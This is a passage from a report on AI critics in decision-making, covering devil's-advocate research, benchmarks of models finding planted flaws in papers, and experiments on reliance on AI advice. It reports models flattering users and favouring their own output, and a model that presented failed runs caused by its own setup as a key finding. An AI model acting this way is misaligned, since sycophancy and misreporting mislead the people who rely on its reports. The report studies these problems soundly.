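When every member was wrong, 12 of the 46 groups whose members disagreed succeeded, compared with 2 of the 28 whose members agreed. These numbers are small, and the benefit of disagreement was only just statistically significant. Stasser and Titus (1985) had found no such benefit, but Klocke (2007) also found that disagreement improved decisions in a hidden profile. Training groups to share information better, which Klocke tried too, increased how much they discussed but had no effect on their decisions.

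Even in the best case, about three quarters of groups chose the wrong pilot when the dissenter was wrong. Groups did much better when the dissenter was right, so the dissenter's accuracy still matters.

Assigned objectors can also help with hidden profiles. In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, teams with a devil's advocate made better decisions but had more personal friction than teams that discussed freely. The benefit may be smaller when the best option is harder to see, according to the article.

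An AI critic's false objections could still do harm, even if they keep people talking. The experiment with students doesn't rule this out, because the students disagreed sincerely, had no other work to get back to, and knew that the group held enough information to find the best candidate. A hospital director who spends an afternoon on a regulation that doesn't exist may have less time to find out about the winter roads.

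A model that has read every relevant document is more like a member of the 19 groups that started with all the information, and it may not need a discussion to find C. But if only a courier driver knows that the road floods, the model can help only by raising a question that leads someone to ask the driver.

### Exercises for one person

Some techniques don't require an opponent. In *Considering the Opposite* (1984), Lord, Lepper and Preston gave students who supported or opposed the death penalty two studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and the other that it doesn't. Without further instructions, students on both sides thought the study they agreed with was better done, and they came away more convinced than before. Asking students to be as objective and unbiased as possible didn't help, but it did help to ask them to consider, at each step, whether they would have judged the study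 the same way if it had produced the opposite result.

So a specific question worked where a general appeal to fairness failed. The same seems to be true of language models, which often keep flattering users after being told not to. A manager could apply the students' question to an AI analysis without a second model, by asking whether he would still trust the method if the projected savings from merging the laboratories had been negative. An AI critic could make this easier by pointing out the assumptions he would have attacked in that case.

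The pre-mortem comes from similar work on individuals. Mitchell, Russo and Pennington (1989), in *Back to the Future*, asked people to explain events. People gave more reasons when they treated an event as certain than when they treated it as only possible. Merely placing the event in the past did not have this effect. The psychologist Gary Klein, who popularised the pre-mortem, later wrote in *Harvard Business Review* that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying reasons for future outcomes. But the experiment measured the number and kind of reasons people gave, not whether those reasons were correct.

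Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) tested the pre-mortem on 178 people, who assessed a plan for handling a flu epidemic. Confidence in the plan fell further after a pre-mortem than after other exercises, such as listing pros and cons. This is useful if people are overconfident, as planners often are. But the researchers couldn't know whether the plan would have worked. A fair test would include some plans known to be good and others known to be bad, and check whether confidence fell more in the bad ones.

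When a model writes the story of the failure, the person reading it doesn't have to imagine it. If the benefit comes from inventing the reasons, a manager who reads five AI-written accounts of failure may get little of it. If it comes from having more reasons to consider, the model could do better than he can. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations. An easy precaution is for the manager to write his own reasons before asking the model for more.

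### Competing hypotheses in a matrix

Intelligence agencies have gone furthest in making the search for contrary evidence a fixed procedure. In the 1970s Richards Heuer of the CIA developed the *analysis of competing hypotheses* (ACH). The analyst lists all the plausible explanations as columns and the evidence as rows, then judges how well each piece of evidence fits each explanation. The analyst favours the explanation with the least evidence against it, regardless of how much evidence supports it.

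*Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020) tested ACH on graffiti cases in which the suspect was either a gang member or a street artist. A simplified matrix with invented evidence might look like this.

| Evidence | Gang member | Street artist |
|---|---|---|
| He owns a lot of spray paint | Consistent | Consistent |
| An informant says he is in a gang | Consistent | Inconsistent |
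| A neighbour says he always paints alone | Inconsistent | Consistent |
| The neighbour's husband repeats her story | Inconsistent | Consistent |
| **Items against** | **2** | **1** |

The first row shows what the method is good for. An investigator who suspected a gang might have been pleased to find the paint, but it fits both explanations and so tells him nothing. (The software that analysts commonly use also weights each item by its credibility and relevance.)

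The last two rows show a weakness in Heuer's method, which gives no guidance on evidence that isn't independent. The husband is only repeating what his wife said, and without him the score would be tied. In earlier work with a colleague, Karvetski and Mandel found that people using ACH tended to count two perfectly correlated clues as if they were separate. Making the overlap more obvious made this worse. Someone who enters the objections of three similar AI models in three rows could easily make the same mistake.

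For the graffiti experiment, the researchers recruited 227 Canadians with university degrees and randomly assigned some to use ACH. The cases had no known answers, so the researchers checked whether each person's probabilities were consistent. For instance, the chances of "gang member" and "street artist" should add up to 100%. ACH users did no better than people with no technique. Both groups gave probabilities whose totals were too high, answered equivalent cases differently, and changed their minds too little in response to the evidence. ACH users also gave weight to evidence that favoured neither explanation.

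Earlier tests they describe are no more encouraging. Intelligence analysts who used ACH on a problem with a known statistical answer were less coherent and slightly less accurate than analysts who used no technique. In another experiment, people's pooled judgements became less accurate after they used ACH. In a third, ACH didn't reduce confirmation bias, which it is meant to prevent.

The systematic review in Coulthart's *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs* (2015) was more favorable, finding moderate to strong evidence for both ACH and devil's advocacy. But several of the discouraging experiments came out later and tested ACH directly, so they should count for more. Coulthart also found that weighting evidence appears to matter more than looking for evidence against a hypothesis. This suggests that a disconfirmation review should spend less effort on generating objections and more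 on checking how good they are.

US law has required intelligence analysts to use structured techniques since 2004, yet one in three of the 80 analysts Coulthart surveyed never used them. In *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, Artner, Girven and Bruce (2017) wrote that agencies had still done little to evaluate systematically whether the techniques worked.

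### Does it matter that a model doesn't mean it?

People know that an AI critic, like Nemeth's devil's advocate, is playing a part. In an interview with Schlitz, *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth said that you can't argue with someone who is pretending. You can argue with a model, but winning means little, because the model may drop its objection after a bad reply as readily as after a good one. Product on Purpose's *Authentic Dissent*, a guide for people who use AI at work, treats AI objections as constructed and uses AI to help create the conditions for real dissent, not to supply it.

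A person who objects also risks something. When an employee tells the chief executive that his plan will end in court, her willingness to say so is evidence that she thinks the problem is serious. A model instructed to object would object to any plan, so the mere fact that it objects is not evidence that it found a serious problem.

That can't be the whole explanation of Nemeth's results, though, because people in her second experiment knew that one devil's advocate believed what she was arguing and still responded to her as they did to the others. Something about the assignment put them off. If the same applies to AI, once someone has told a model to object, its objections would be little more effective even if it "really" thought the plan was bad. This is another reason to ask a model an open question first. If it recommends against the plan without being told to, its answer is closer to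 sincere dissent, whether or not models have beliefs.

The argument for AI critics starts with the drawbacks of human devil's advocates that Schweiger and his colleagues measured. A human devil's advocate has to keep working with the people she criticizes, so she may go easy on them, and they may resent her if she doesn't. A model has no career or working relationships to protect. It can criticize the chief executive's plan in the same terms as an intern's, provided that the prompt hides whose plan it is. It can also produce a ten-page critique at any hour.

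Devil's advocates also seem able to help without believing their own objections, since assigned objectors improved decisions in many experiments, sometimes with only a written critique. Nobody in the experiments above faced an AI critic, and people may react to one differently, perhaps with less irritation or less attention. Chiang and colleagues tested this more directly by giving groups an AI devil's advocate.

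An AI critic is probably better than no critic but worse than a well-informed colleague who disagrees, so it shouldn't become an excuse for not asking that colleague. A manager who has to answer a role-played critic may, like Nemeth's participants, mostly collect reasons why he was right. His reply is still useful, but someone less attached to the plan should decide whether it answers the objections.

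Nemeth does know of one assigned exercise that she thinks comes close to real dissent. After staff at the investment firm Finchwood Capital decide to buy a stock, they must spend several days writing a memo on why the decision is wrong, and then answer questions about it. She gives no figures on whether this has improved the firm's returns, but she thinks it helps because people who seriously work through the opposite case start to see the downside for themselves. If she is right, a firm that has a model write the memo loses much of the benefit.

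## Tests of how well AI systems find real flaws

A model's memo is useful if its objections are right, even though staff may learn less from it than from writing their own. Researchers measure this by giving AI systems documents with known flaws and counting how many the systems find. Most of these tests use research papers, which are easy to obtain and contain many checkable claims.

### Planting flaws and counting objections

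Some researchers test AI systems on real errors. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025), for example, uses 91 errors from 83 papers. But real errors are slow to collect, and retraction notices often don't say exactly what was wrong. Most researchers therefore plant errors in papers that seem sound.

In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) started with 623 papers from a machine-learning conference. A model listed each paper's main claims and rewrote passages to undermine one of them. The researchers then threw out any error that the same model could find in a fresh session. They gave the altered papers to five models, each of which could return up to ten suspicious passages, ranked by importance. Without that limit, a model could have got a perfect score by returning the whole paper.

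GPT-5 did best, finding the planted error in 39% of papers within ten passages but in only 19% within its first three. These scores are low partly because the researchers had filtered out easy errors, leaving only 7% of the ones GPT-5 wrote. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak 2026), models caught the first set of errors so easily that Litvak had to write subtler ones. A detection rate depends heavily on how hard the test is, so it's safer to compare systems on the same test than to treat any one figure as the rate at which AI finds flaws.

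Researchers call the share of known flaws that a critic finds its *recall*, and the share of its objections that are right its *precision*. Suppose the analysis of the hospital merger has five flaws and a critic raises 20 objections. Four of the objections each identify a different flaw, and the rest are false. The critic's recall is 80% (4/5) and its precision is 20% (4/20). A critic can get high recall by objecting to everything, or high precision by mentioning only one obvious mistake. Both measures matter because, as the earlier calculation showed, a critic that finds many flaws can still make decisions worse if it raises enough false objections.

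Precision is harder to measure because an objection that matches no planted error may be false or may identify a mistake in the original paper. To tell the difference, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, also gave each critic an unaltered copy of every paper and checked its objections to that copy. Panels of AI models judged the objections about citations and general issues, and software checked those about mathematics and numbers.

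### What the critics catch

OpenAI published two early studies. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), people looking for flaws in written answers found more of them when they could read a model's critiques. The increase was largest for minor flaws, but they also found a greater number of serious ones. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), contractors hid subtle bugs in code that ChatGPT had written, then ranked critiques of the code. Longer critiques were more likely to contain nitpicks and invented bugs.

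In Litvak's test, the model that caught more errors also made more comments. Claude Opus 4.8 made 227 comments on ten psychology papers and caught 52 of the 100 planted errors, while GPT-5.5 made 512 comments and caught 71. GPT-5.5 caught 19 more errors but made 285 more comments, or 15 extra comments for each extra error. Litvak didn't check how many of these comments were right.

*To Err Is Human* (2025) tested an AI system that looked for mistakes in 60 randomly chosen AI papers. Researchers confirmed 263 of the 316 mistakes it reported, or 83%, but considered only 86 of them substantive. Only about a quarter of the reported mistakes were therefore both real and substantive. The system's own severity labels helped somewhat. It labelled 76 of the confirmed mistakes as substantive, and the researchers agreed about 62 of them. In a separate test, the system found 60% of 90 planted mistakes.

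In one of the most careful of these tests, Zubeldia and colleagues planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning, and tried 12 AI reviewers. The errors ranged from subtle, such as a changed sign in a minor term of an equation, to blatant, such as percentages adding up to more than 100. On the astrophysics papers, the researchers' own system, Skepthical, did best, finding 71% of the errors. Skepthical combines models from three developers with tools for checking calculations and citations. On the machine-learning papers, GPT-5.5 found 81% with a long, detailed prompt, though its lead over Skepthical was not statistically significant.

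Results depended heavily on the model and the prompt. When Zubeldia and colleagues used a one-sentence prompt to request a referee report, GPT-5.5 found 60% of the errors in the astrophysics papers and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 12%. A prompt of nearly a thousand lines, with instructions on what to check and how, raised Gemini's score to 37% but hardly changed GPT-5.5's. An organisation that asks a weak model "What's wrong with this plan?" may therefore learn very little, even though the same model could have found more with detailed instructions.

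In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted errors in papers from eight fields, including econometrics and genomics. Their best combination was GPT-5.5 running in OpenAIReview, a program that goes through a paper passage by passage while keeping a running summary. It caught 72% of the errors, including 85% of flawed experiments and 83% of false claims, but only 47% of small changes to formulas and numbers. This is encouraging for the use of AI to critique business analysis, where a false claim usually matters more than a small error in a formula.

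| Test | Best system | Known flaws found | Objections judged false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xi and colleagues | GPT-5 | 39% | Not measured |
| *To Err Is Human* | Its own checker | 60% | 17% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | GPT-5.5 in OpenAIReview | 72% | Not measured |
| Litvak | GPT-5.5 | 71% | Not measured |
| Zubeldia and colleagues, astrophysics | Skepthical | 71% | 3% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues, machine learning | GPT-5.5, long prompt | 81% | 13% |

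Newer models probably do better. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open-source models, includes a test on 200 papers with 717 known issues. GPT-6 Astra found every issue in 92 of the papers, while none of the other ten models did so in more than 49. But the average model found only 35% of the places where a paper's prose claimed more than its mathematics supported, compared with 50% of the issues in formal results. When models did find an issue, they gave both the right severity and the right account of what was wrong only 41% to 56% of the time, depending on the model. In a disconfirmation review, a manager can easily rebut a badly described objection without noticing the real flaw behind it.

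Critics have particular trouble noticing missing information. Litvak planted some errors by deleting text, and all seven errors that no system caught were of this kind. In one paper, he removed the statements that the researchers had registered their plans in advance and reported everything they measured. A careful reader would have asked whether they had left out any inconvenient results, but none of the 11 systems flagged that possibility. The gap in West Midlands Police's evidence was similar, because a critic that didn't check for information about Greece or Denmark would see nothing wrong in a report based on Dutch evidence.

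None of these tests used a business plan. The closest is probably *Tampered ML* (2026), in which models compare original experiment designs from 981 papers with versions that contain a planted flaw. Some correct answers depended on which design the model saw first, so researchers have to show each pair in both orders. Even then, choosing the better of two designs is easier than finding the flaw in one, and a director usually has only one analysis to review.

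It also helps to let the critic run the code and data behind an analysis. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* describes a project in which 936 AI agents each produced a study. Reviews based on the text alone missed errors in the code, some of which the agents' own journal found by running the code and data. For the hospitals, this would mean giving the critic the spreadsheet behind the $2.4 million as well as the paragraph that mentions it.

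*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that reviewed all 22,977 papers that reached full review at a major AI conference, alongside the usual human reviewers. In a voluntary survey, the conference's authors and reviewers rated the AI reviews as better than the human ones at finding technical errors, but more likely to overstress minor points and to contain technical errors of their own. About half of the reviewers who answered thought the AI had missed something that a person would probably have caught.

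Nguyen and colleagues pooled human and AI comments on 70 papers. People had written 39% of all the comments, but 80% of those about the paper as a whole, such as whether it was new or worth doing. An AI critic may therefore be better at finding the wrong courier time than at questioning the hospitals' reasons for merging their laboratories.

### Siding with the user

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng and colleagues found that 11 models approved of users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In their experiments, which had 2,405 participants, people who got sycophantic advice about a personal conflict became less willing to repair the conflict. The sycophantic answers were also less likely to mention the other person or their point of view. If an AI critic had the same tendency, Kim might have learned very little from it about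 how the studio's founders read their contract.

Participants rated the sycophantic answers as better and had more trust in the model that gave them. So an organisation that picks its AI critic by asking managers which one they found most helpful is likely to pick a bad one.

Advice about personal conflicts is fairly different from criticism of a plan. Seo and colleagues' experiments with wrong suggestions are more similar, and they remain the best reason to hide the preferred answer from the critic. But removing the manager's name and the words "we think" from an analysis that recommends a merger won't hide that answer, because the arguments for the merger remain on every page. The colleague can partly avoid this problem by giving the critic the list of claims and the source documents first, and the full analysis later.

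An organisation can also measure the problem for itself by submitting the same analysis in separate sessions, once as the user's own plan and once as a plan the user dislikes, and comparing the objections. If serious objections appear only in the second session, the critic is responding to the user's opinion. Running each version several times would help, since a model's objections vary somewhat between runs.

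### Favouring its own work

Epoch AI, a research group, tests models on tasks from its own work, such as planning research projects. In November 2026 it found that models preferred their own output to better work by people (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). This could matter whenever an organisation asks a model to compare a plan the model wrote with one the staff wrote.

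Better models may not solve this. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports on a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, who found that greater capability didn't reduce the preference and could strengthen it.

AI systems can also miss flaws in their own work, which is a somewhat different problem from preferring it. In an earlier round of Epoch AI's tests, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set the limit on their output too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models, according to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026). Someone who hadn't designed the experiment might have wondered why so many answers were blank.

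Hiding the author's name is an easy precaution, but a model may still favour text that reads like its own. Lu and colleagues' results suggest that using a model from a different family is a better precaution.

Even this may not be enough when a person wrote one of the plans. Dataconomy describes an experiment in which models chose between consumer products, academic papers and films based on short descriptions. Every model tested tended to choose the items that another AI model had described. The researchers ran each comparison in both orders to rule out position as the explanation. People had a much weaker preference, or none. So if the hospital asks a second model to compare the AI's merger plan with the laboratory manager's alternative, the AI's plan may start with an advantage. The colleague could reduce both plans to plain lists of claims before the comparison, though traces of a recognizable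 style may survive even in a list.

### Missing the same flaws

When two of the models Kim and colleagues studied were both wrong, they often chose the same wrong answer. The tests on papers can show how much these shared errors limit a team of critics.

Several AI systems together appear to find more flaws than one alone. In Litvak's test, the best single system caught 71 errors, and all 11 together caught 93. Nguyen and colleagues' six models together caught 83%, compared with 72% for the best one. In *K2-Horizon*, 11 models together found 90% of the issues. Litvak also ran each general-purpose model three times, but the repeats found nothing new, so rerunning one model was no substitute for using several.

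Litvak's 11 systems all missed the same error far more often than independent critics would have. The best system missed 29% of errors and the worst missed 70%. If their misses were unrelated, the chance of all 11 missing the same error would be the product of their miss rates, or about 1 in 6,500. In fact, they all missed 7 out of 100. Some of the systems were versions of the same model, and some errors are hard for any reader, human or AI. Whatever the reason, a second critic gives a director less extra help than its own score suggests.

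Models also favour similar business strategies. Researchers led by Esade, a business school in Barcelona, asked ChatGPT, Claude and other models to choose between opposing strategies in seven common business dilemmas. Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026) report in *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got "Trendslop" in Return* that, regardless of differences between the companies, the models mostly favoured standing out from competitors over selling a standard product, helping workers with AI over replacing them, and the long term over the short term. Fortune (2026) quotes the researchers as writing that a model isn't the colleague who "pushes back when everyone gets comfortable".

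These may often be good choices, but the models recommended them to companies in very different situations. Suppose the hospitals want to buy a machine that replaces the staff who sort blood samples. A critic could easily produce the popular argument for keeping the staff and giving them better tools, whether or not it suits this laboratory. If the hospitals had proposed that option instead, the critic might struggle to make a good case against it, and so might a model from another developer.

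A sensible response is to ask for objections that depend on the organisation's own facts, such as how many samples the staff mislabel now. A reviewer can then check whether each objection would apply to any hospital. If it would, it probably doesn't help much in judging this plan. The Esade study didn't test this remedy, and a model can still attach a local figure to a fashionable argument.

### Inventing objections

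Zubeldia and colleagues found that most of the AI systems they tested as reviewers raised few clearly false objections. Apart from two small open-weight systems, fewer than 9% of each system's objections to unaltered astrophysics papers were false. On machine-learning papers, the share was under 10% for six of the other nine systems and between 11% and 23% for the other three.

Mathematical objections were much less reliable than general ones. Across the stronger systems, only 3% of general objections were false, compared with 30% of mathematical objections in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. So the hospital's colleague should be especially suspicious when a critic claims a formula is wrong, and should redo the calculation before passing the objection on.

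These percentages look more reassuring than they are, because they are shares of objections and a decision-maker also cares about shares of documents. With the long prompt, GPT-5.5 raised 69 objections to the 15 unaltered machine-learning papers, and 9 of them were false. That is only 13% of the objections. But if each false objection fell on a different paper, 9 of the 15 papers, or 60%, drew one. In the earlier example, a critic did more harm than good once more than about half of sound analyses drew a serious objection that nobody checked. Skepthical raised only 4 false objections to the same papers, so at most 27% of them drew one. (Some of these objections may have been too minor to change anyone's mind, and the count leaves out the ones that the judges found ambiguous.)

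User complaints support the same conclusion. Nguyen and colleagues put OpenAIReview on a public website, where it made 27,587 comments on researchers' papers. Users disliked 283 of them. An AI judge classed 39% of the disliked comments as false, 17% as trivial, and 15% as demanding too much detail. It classed another 22% as correct, so an organisation shouldn't treat a manager's annoyance as proof that an objection is false. Users voted on only 2.5% of comments, which is too few to estimate how many were false overall.

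Requiring evidence for each objection seems to help, especially if the system can't skip the step. Skepthical, which has to fetch and read the sources that a paper cites, caught 47% of the planted citation errors in astrophysics papers. No other system caught more than 27%. One of the others, the coding agent Claude Code, had very similar instructions and could have fetched the same sources, but it never did. On machine-learning papers, fetching made no clear difference, perhaps because the models already knew that literature. Internal documents are more like the astrophysics papers, or even less familiar to the models, since no model will have learned the contents of a hospital's courier log in training.

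*Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tests whether models notice wrong citations in legal documents. The models nearly always noticed when a citation named the wrong case, but they often accepted one that named the right case and pointed to the wrong passage, because the passage was on the same topic. On the hardest examples from court opinions, they caught between 37% and 61% of the errors. When a prompt made them work more closely from the cited page, they caught more errors but also rejected more correct citations. A critic that has to quote a source for every objection may similarly quote a relevant passage that doesn't support its point, so someone still has to check the source.

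Another possible safeguard is to have the critic review its own objections. The system that Biswas and colleagues describe did this, checking for unsupported claims and inconsistencies with the paper before writing the final review. Survey respondents still thought its reviews were more likely than human ones to contain technical errors. The self-review may have removed some false objections, but the survey can't show how many, because respondents didn't see reviews produced without it.

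Finally, the critic can be allowed to answer "no serious flaw found", which should reduce false objections, although none of these tests compared the same critic with and without that permission. A more restrained critic can also miss more real flaws. With the one-sentence prompt, only 1% of Claude Opus 4.7's objections to unaltered astrophysics papers were false, but it found just 37% of the planted errors. With the long prompt, these figures were 5% and 53%. The long prompt is probably better for decisions where missing a flaw would do great harm, provided that someone checks the critic's findings.

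An organisation that requires a counter-case every time can still let the critic write the best case it can, then state whether any of its objections is strong enough to change the decision. To test whether these verdicts are reliable, the organisation could mix into the critic's work some old analyses that turned out to be sound and others with planted flaws, and measure how often the critic clears each kind.

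## Experiments with individuals who receive AI advice

A critic that clears sound analyses and flags flawed ones helps only if the decision-maker listens to it. To study how people respond to AI advice, researchers usually give them problems with known answers, make some of the advice wrong on purpose, and randomly vary what accompanies the advice. Few of these experiments include a real case against the advice, and most vary something simpler, such as whether the AI explains its answer. But many measure responses to right and wrong advice separately, so they can show whether a safeguard helps people tell the two apart or just makes them trust all advice less.

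### Equal accuracy with different mistakes

Two people can be right equally often and still make very different mistakes. Suppose two hospital directors each review 100 plans, 50 sound and 50 flawed.

| | Sound plans approved | Flawed plans approved | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First director** | 42 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 67 |
| **Second director** | 25 of 50 | 8 of 50 | 67 |

The first director approves plans readily, while the second asks for more evidence. If approving a flawed plan is a loss of 3 units and rejecting a sound one is a loss of 1, as in the earlier example, the first director's losses from mistakes total 83 units and the second's total 49.

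Signal detection theory gives a way to measure this difference. Let *H* be the share of sound plans that a director approves and *F* the share of flawed plans she approves. The function *Z* converts each share into a position on a bell curve, so that 16% becomes about −1, 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. *Sensitivity* measures how well she tells sound plans from flawed ones:

*d′* = *Z*(*H*) − *Z*(*F*).

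The *decision criterion* measures how much evidence she demands before approving:

*c* = −½[*Z*(*H*) + *Z*(*F*)].

Both directors have a sensitivity of about 1, so they are equally discerning. The second is more cautious, with a criterion of about +0.5 compared with about −0.5 for the first.

Benk and Miller used these measures to test whether AI recommendations change how much evidence people demand. They showed 290 people in the UK sets of 16 words, taken from puzzles full of misleading clues, and asked whether a particular theme was present. Each person did ten rounds with feedback and then ten without. One group had no AI. The others had help from one of four designs of an AI system that was right 70% of the time.

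| Design | Criterion compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Recommendation only | −0.19 |
| Recommendation with an explanation and signs of uncertainty | −0.34 |
| Recommendation with a tool for exploring alternative interpretations | −0.21 |
| Evidence and uncertainty, with no recommendation | −0.09 (not significant) |

Accuracy and sensitivity didn't differ significantly between the groups, but everyone who received a recommendation needed less evidence to accept a theme. People with a lower threshold accept more themes that are present and more that aren't, and these effects can roughly cancel out in the overall score. An organisation that checked only how often its managers were right would therefore miss the change.

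The third design is the most relevant to counter-cases, since it gave people a recommendation along with other ways to read the evidence. Their threshold was about as low as that of people who saw only the recommendation, so attaching alternatives to an AI recommendation may not be enough. However, people in this group didn't have to answer the alternatives, and the tool presented no arguments for them. A counter-case that someone has to rebut in writing might have a larger effect.

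A lower threshold isn't always worse. People without AI were very cautious, with a criterion of about 1.2, so even the groups that received recommendations were still cautious. A lower threshold would matter more in decisions where approving something bad does much more harm than rejecting something good.

People who saw the evidence without a recommendation took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 seconds for those who saw only a recommendation. Two of the groups given recommendations, the one that saw only a recommendation and the one that also saw explanations, lowered their threshold further between the first ten rounds and the last ten. People who knew more about the task were better at spotting themes but no more cautious. Benk and Miller conclude that expertise gives no protection. That conclusion is broad for a study of members of the public doing word puzzles, and it may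 not apply to a medical director judging a laboratory plan.

AI advice can also affect whether people decide at all. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people answered hard questions and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions on which the AI's advice was wrong. With AI available, people almost stopped declining. They were right about a third as often as people without AI, yet nearly twice as confident. When the researchers paid for right answers and penalised wrong ones, people with AI declined more often, but still far less often than those without it. This is a good reason for a director to list "wait for more information" as an option before opening the analysis.

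### Explanations, sources and evidence

A natural safeguard is to make the AI explain its answers. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested this with 308 American adults, who answered hard yes-or-no and either-or questions with help from a fictional AI called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, three clickable sources, both, or neither.

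| What came with the answer | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% |
| Both | 80% | 77% |

(People followed wrong answers so often partly because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong.)

Explanations made people follow the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. Sources made them follow right answers more and wrong answers less, as a good safeguard should. Participants got about 45% of questions right when the AI gave only an answer and 53% when it included sources.

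These results depend on how often the AI is right. If Theta had been right 80% of the time and people had followed it at the same rates, they would have scored 58% with an answer alone, 66% with explanations, 65% with sources and 69% with both. Explanations would have helped about as much as sources, despite increasing overreliance. An organisation with a very accurate AI could harm itself by removing explanations because of an experiment in which half of the answers were wrong.

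Some of Theta's explanations contradicted themselves. One put more than two thirds of South America's people in Brazil, but listed populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. People followed 70% of wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83% of those with consistent ones. Kim and colleagues hadn't planted the contradictions, which appeared for only three questions, so something else about those questions might explain the difference. Still, it makes sense for a critic to look for contradictions within an analysis, since a busy reader can confirm one in seconds.

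Sources helped even though 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. People who clicked were right 60% of the time, compared with 49% when people had sources but didn't click. The sources may have helped them, or careful people may be more likely to click.

More people read the evidence when they can open it without leaving the page. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, asked 208 people to judge an AI fact-checker's verdicts on eight claims. Half the verdicts were wrong. For each claim, people could open two documents on the same page, and then chose whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research. About 64% opened both documents for every claim. They used 73% of the right verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones.

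The type of explanation made no significant difference. Some people read reasons for the verdict, others read reasons for the AI's uncertainty, and a third group got only the verdict and a percentage. But everyone had the documents, so the experiment can't show how much the documents reduced overreliance. People could also choose more research without penalty, which probably made it easier for them to reject a verdict than it would be for a director with a deadline.

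Of the people without a written explanation, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55% and 57% in the other groups. So a well-written counter-case might make a director feel that she doesn't need to look at the courier's log herself. The colleague can make this less likely by pasting the relevant lines of the log beside the objection.

Adding more analysis doesn't reliably help. In *From Text to Trust* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), people predicted incomes and reoffending with advice from a simple statistical model. GPT-4 commented on each fact about the person being assessed, explaining how it might support the model's prediction. Showing participants all these comments, together or one at a time, didn't significantly improve their accuracy. In a second experiment, an algorithm chose which comments to show, using data on how earlier participants had reacted. People then saw fewer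 comments, made more accurate decisions and relied less on wrong predictions. An organisation that makes a few big decisions a year won't have the data for such an algorithm, but someone can still remove the weak objections before the director reads the rest.

### Making people think first

*Cognitive forcing* means designing a system so that people have to think for themselves before they can use its advice. In the version Warren and colleagues describe, people make their own prediction before they see the AI's. The hospital director did this when she wrote down her first judgement of the merger. Other versions make people wait for the advice or work to get it.

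*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) tested three safeguards on 400 people. Everyone answered two hard logic questions from a law school entrance test and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They then saw advice from GPT-4o, selected by the researchers to include both good and bad examples, and answered again. One group got ordinary advice. A second also got a disclaimer telling them to verify it. A third got advice with the words the model was less certain about highlighted in red or pink. The fourth got the argument for an answer, or the steps of a calculation, but had to work out the answer themselves.

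The results for the logic questions cover people whose first answer differed from the AI's.

| Type of advice | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66% | 56% |
| With a disclaimer | 71% | 44% |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% |
| With the answer left implicit | 58% | 37% |

All three safeguards reduced overreliance. The highlighting and the implicit answers also seemed to make people reject more good advice, but these increases could be due to chance. Only the disclaimer significantly improved the balance between following right and wrong advice, and none of the three significantly changed how many questions people got right.

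A more accurate AI would make the trade-off worse. If the AI were right in 80 of 100 disagreements with people, then at the rates in the table, highlighting would lead them to reject about 4 more pieces of wrong advice and about 11 more pieces of right advice. Implicit answers would lead them to reject about 4 more pieces of wrong advice and 6 more of right advice. In both cases, people would do better with ordinary advice.

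The disclaimer was the simplest safeguard and performed best, but it had no clear benefit for the bean estimates. People saw it on only four questions, and Bo and colleagues warn that they may learn to ignore a warning that is always there. People could also learn to ignore a counter-case attached to every analysis. Leaving the answer implicit had a much larger effect on the bean estimates, where people had to do the last step of arithmetic. The share who moved towards bad advice fell from 85% to 57%, but the share who moved towards good advice also fell, from 91% to 67%. People also spent nearly twice as long on the advice, relative to their time on the original question.

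Everyone in this experiment answered before seeing the advice, and more than half still followed wrong advice on logic questions when it came without a safeguard. So writing down a first judgement doesn't fully protect people from wrong advice. It may have helped somewhat, but the experiment had no comparison group that saw the advice straight away.

An AI can also encourage thought by asking questions. *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) reports a trial of this by the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a British organisation that applies behavioural science to policy. The final sample was 3,793 adults in the UK and the US, who faced scenarios that tend to bring out well-known biases. One group had no AI, a second could choose to consult a chatbot, and the other two had to consult one. The chatbot gave the third group direct advice, but for the fourth it was instructed to ask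 questions instead of giving answers. The suggested questions included "What are we assuming is true here from the start?"

In one scenario, people had booked a hotel room for a club meeting and then learned that a better room was free. Without AI, people who had paid $300 or £300 were 29 percentage points more likely to stick with the hotel than people who had paid $30 or £30. Direct advice reduced this gap to 16 points. The gap was about 24 points with the questioning chatbot, not clearly different from the gap without AI.

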